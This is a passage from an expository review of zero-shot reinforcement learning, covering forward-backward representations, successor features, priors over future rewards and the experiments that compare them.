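Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start from the earlier formula for a policy's value, which multiplies rewards by expected discounted visits. It lets them separate what the agent can learn in advance from what it has to be told. Let M(s,a,s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Then

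Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) · r(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the charging point in three steps and stays there has M = 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29 for that state. M depends on the transitions and the policy but not on the reward.

Storing a separate M for every policy would take far too much memory, so the method approximates it with two neural networks, F and B, which each output d numbers:

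M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the log that consists of state s′. F describes where the agent will go if it follows π_z. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes B(s′) as a summary of the possible routes to s′. Substituting the approximation into the formula for Q gives

Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z) · z_r,

where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the log.

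The method defines π_z as the policy that picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. If the agent sets z to z_r, this score is the Q-value of π_z itself. The policy then always takes the action with the highest Q-value under π_z, and any policy that does this with its own Q-values is optimal.

In practice, the method has four steps:

1. The agent collects transitions without rewards, for example by following π_z for random codes.
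2. Each training step draws a random code, a transition from s to s₁, and an unrelated state s′ from the log. It adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits to s′ from s equal γ times the predicted visits from s₁. A separate term adds the present visit to s.
3. When the reward function arrives, the agent averages r·B over states in the log to get z. If the task is to reach a single state g, it can simply use B(g).
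4. The agent follows π_z.

The agent can also combine codes. To reach g while avoiding a state h, it uses B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets how bad h is. In Touati and Ollivier's mazes, agents avoided forbidden areas that nobody had specified during training.

The theorem requires a large code. With 1,000 states and five actions, a reward function can have 5,000 independent values. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact F and B then need codes of at least 5,000 numbers. With shorter codes, the error in the optimal Q-values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, if a reward is uncorrelated with B, its code is zero and the agent has no preference among actions. Short codes also blur rewards. In one of Touati and Ollivier's mazes, an agent with 25-number codes (d = 25) often stopped next to its goal instead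 of reaching it.

Training may not converge either, because F predicts the behaviour of policies that depend on F. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard convergence proof fails for this reason. In a test with three states, the method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative learns to predict which states are visited by one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once. Performance rose by 24% on average over ten groups of tasks. The score on a simulated quadruped rose from 246 to 645, but other methods did better in tasks with a single goal and no camera images.

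### Telling the agent which features matter

If the designer knows that future rewards will depend only on some features φ(s,a), the method can train B on those features alone. Touati and Ollivier prove that the same guarantee then holds for every reward that is a function of φ, not only for weighted sums of the features. In the grid, if reward depends only on position, a code of 100 numbers, one for each position, is enough in principle, instead of 5,000.

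F still needs the full state. In a test on the video game Ms. Pacman, φ was the character's position on the screen. The monsters affected which positions the agent could reach, though not the reward, so F received the screen images. The agent's success rate rose with the size of the code, and the best version matched a method designed specifically for reaching goals.

*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* gives a map φ for each of its simulated bodies:

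| Body | Numbers in the state | Features given to B | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass in a maze | 4 | Horizontal and vertical position | Reach one of 20 goals |
| Cheetah | 17 | Forward speed, angular momentum | Walk and run, forwards and backwards |
| Walker | 24 | Forward speed, torso height, torso orientation | Stand, walk, run, flip |
| Hopper | 15 | Forward speed, torso height above the foot | Stand, hop and flip, including backwards |
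| Quadruped | 78 | Torso velocity, torso orientation | Stand, walk, run, jump |

Some of these tasks have rewards that depend on quantities their maps leave out, so the guarantee does not cover them. The walker's and hopper's maps leave out angular momentum, which the flip rewards include, and the quadruped's map leaves out the height of its body, which the jump reward includes. On these tasks, the agent acts as if all states with the same features had their average reward, just as the earlier learner gave both shallow and deep mud −26.

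The paper is mainly about how to collect the data. It trains five versions of F with a shared B and follows the policy whose Q-values differ most among them. On 15 tasks, this did as well as or better than following random codes by the end of training, and it reached that performance with much less data. The advantage was smaller for the cheetah, where random codes already explored fairly well. The paper does not compare its maps with a B trained on the full state, so these results do not show how much knowing φ helped.

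### Four priors over future rewards

A designer who can't name the relevant features may still expect rewards to be dense, smooth or sparse. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) expresses such expectations as priors and works out which policies and features give the highest average value under each prior. Suppose the log contains four equally common states, A, B, C and D, so ρ = ¼ for each.

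- **White noise.** The reward of each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ, which is 4 here. The reward at A reveals nothing about the reward at B.
- **Smooth.** States one step apart tend to have similar rewards. Ollivier calls this the Dirichlet prior, but it is unrelated to the Dirichlet distribution mentioned earlier.
- **Single goal.** One state, drawn at random from the log, has a reward of 1/ρ and the others have 0. In the example, the goal has a reward of 4.
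- **Scattered.** This is the prior from the first section, with several randomly weighted goals. If the weights are standard normal draws divided by the square root of the number of goals, this prior approaches white noise as the number of goals grows.

The factor 1/ρ keeps the average reward over the log at 1 under the single-goal prior. As the designer divides the room into smaller cells, the goal cell makes up less of the log and its reward rises to compensate. With a fixed reward of 1, every Q-value would instead shrink towards zero, because the agent would hardly ever land on the exact goal.

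### One policy for many rewards

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of the four states, but the code shows only which pair it is in, A and B or C and D. If the code indicates A and B, the average of the possible rewards is 2 at A, 2 at B and 0 elsewhere. Ollivier proves that, for any code, the best policy is the optimal policy for the average of the rewards possible under that code.

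Like Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, the proof relies on the fact that a policy's average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. This fact applies here because the agent sees only the code, so it visits each state equally often whichever reward is true. If A is closer than B, the best policy goes to A and stays there, earning 4 per step half the time and nothing otherwise.

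A person would check A and, if it was empty, try B. The agent can't do this because it receives no rewards after it computes the code. Ollivier stresses that the framework assumes the user can specify the reward exactly and that the agent won't need to adjust. A designer who wants to avoid gambles can penalise the variance of the outcome across rewards. Under white noise, this penalty favours policies that spread their visits over more states. However, Ollivier sees no obvious way to train successor features with it.

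### The prior hidden in successor features

Successor features are an older way to prepare for new rewards. The agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature φ₁ to φ_d under many policies. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that learning these totals needs no reward signal, and that they give the value of a policy for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. When the agent is given a reward, it uses least squares to find the weights w that best reconstruct it, then runs the policy for w·φ.

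In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and Agarwal (2026) point out that such agents are close to optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of their features. For other rewards, the agent ignores whatever the features miss. Ollivier proves that this is optimal on average under the white-noise prior. Under that prior, the part of the reward that the features miss is independent of the part they capture and averages zero, so w·φ is exactly the average reward for the code. Using successor features therefore means assuming white noise, although their designers never state this.

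When rewards are sparse, the assumption can lead the agent to the wrong state. Suppose there is a single feature, with values 1, 2, 3 and 4 at A, B, C and D, and the goal is C. The average of r·φ is 3 and the average of φ² is 7.5, so the least-squares weight is 0.4. The reconstructed rewards are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, so the agent goes to D instead of C. The weight is positive for every goal, so the agent always goes to D.

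Yet the weight uniquely identifies the goal, since it is 0.13 for A, 0.27 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.53 for D. An agent trained under the single-goal prior would learn that 0.40 means C and go there, whereas successor features prepare the wrong policy for the same weight.

The forward-backward method has a similar hidden assumption. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows that the code it computes for a reward is also a projection of that reward onto learned features. Ollivier concludes that if the designer knows the distribution of future tasks, there is no reason to expect forward-backward features to be the best for that distribution.

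### Features that cover only two states

Ollivier also derives the best features for each prior, and dense priors lead to very narrow ones. For example, suppose the code is a single number and the agent can quickly reach any state and stay there. Under a white noise prior, the best feature is positive at one state, negative at another and zero everywhere else.

In the example, such a feature could be 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at C and D. The agent goes to whichever of A and B has the higher reward and earns 1.13 per step on average. A feature that is 1 at A and B and −1 at C and D uses all four rewards but shows only which pair has the higher total reward, and an agent using it earns 0.80 per step on average. A smooth prior leads to equally narrow features, but the two states they compare are further apart because nearby states have similar rewards and comparing them reveals little.

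The narrow feature is useless for a single goal at C or D, because both give a code of zero. Under the single-goal prior, a good feature needs a different value at every state. A designer who wrongly expects dense rewards may therefore get an agent that can't distinguish many sparse tasks, even when someone describes the goal precisely.

Ollivier suggests training one set of features on a mixture of dense and sparse priors by choosing a prior at random for each training step. This might keep the features from becoming too narrow, but Ollivier says how much it would help is unclear. The paper contains proofs and algorithms but no experiments.

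### Experiments with different task distributions

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) contains the closest experimental comparison of priors. Most methods train their policies on codes drawn uniformly from all directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the white-noise prior gives the same distribution of directions. Bendib and colleagues instead take random stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features along each, and use the direction of the total as a code. They fit a distribution to these codes and train the policies on samples from it.

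They argue that most uniform codes are uninformative because they reward combinations of features that no behaviour can change much. For a fixed set of behaviours, the average variance in return between policies is the total variance of their feature sums divided by d, the number of features. Suppose behaviours differ in five directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The average variance in return is 0.1 with 50 features and 0.005 with 1,000, which is small enough for training noise to hide easily.

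On three simulated robots, codes from the data did better than uniform codes in 13 of 15 tests and about as well in the other two, with an average improvement of 20%. The difference grew with the number of features. With 750 or 1,000 features, policies trained on uniform codes almost failed on two of the robots, while those trained on codes from the data remained fairly stable. Mixing uniform codes into training made almost every method worse.

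That last result does not refute Ollivier's proposal to mix priors. Bendib and colleagues fixed the features before training the policies in most of their methods, and all their training rewards were weighted sums of features. A clear weakness of their prior is also that behaviour that is rare in the log will be rare in training. The test tasks, such as walking and running, were behaviours the log was likely to contain.

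Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, use knowledge of sparsity when the reward arrives. They keep the trained policies fixed and change how the agent chooses its code. Least squares fits the reward across all states, so when nearly all of them have a low reward, it can fit those well and still get the goal wrong. Their method, BLS, divides the states into high-reward and low-reward groups and widens the gap between the groups' reconstructed rewards. A second term, with weight λ, keeps the result close to the least-squares fit.

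On nine sparse-reward tasks, BLS raised the average success rate over five ways of learning features from 28.7% to 35.1%. In one maze, least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500, while BLS succeeded 87.7% of the time with 50 and 79.6% with 500. BLS also improved results on most of the dense-reward tasks, usually by less. A small λ worked best on sparse tasks and a large one on dense tasks, so it helps to know in advance which kind to expect.

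BLS can only choose among the policies prepared during training. In the four-state example, no weight on the single feature makes C the best state, so BLS could not correct that failure. Tu and colleagues also have no proof that widening the gap brings the agent's behaviour closer to optimal.

### When the reward comes from a person

All these experiments supply the reward in a convenient form. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* uses 10,000 reward labels to compute a code, and Bendib and colleagues use 5,120 for each task. A program can produce these labels instantly, but a person would need a long time and would have to repeat the work for every new task.

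Labeling random states is also a poor way to find a rare goal. If the goal makes up one in 10,000 states in the log, 5,120 random labels have a 60% chance of missing it. Every label is then zero, so the code is also zero and gives the agent no information about where to go. If the user can name the goal state, the forward-backward method avoids this problem by using B(g) directly.

In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot and Lefort (2026) consider a user who can only react to what the agent does. No dataset of states and rewards exists in advance, so the agent has to explore to find the reward. They propose exploring with the policies the agent has already prepared. The agent then has to learn about the reward as it acts, which the zero-shot setting was meant to avoid.
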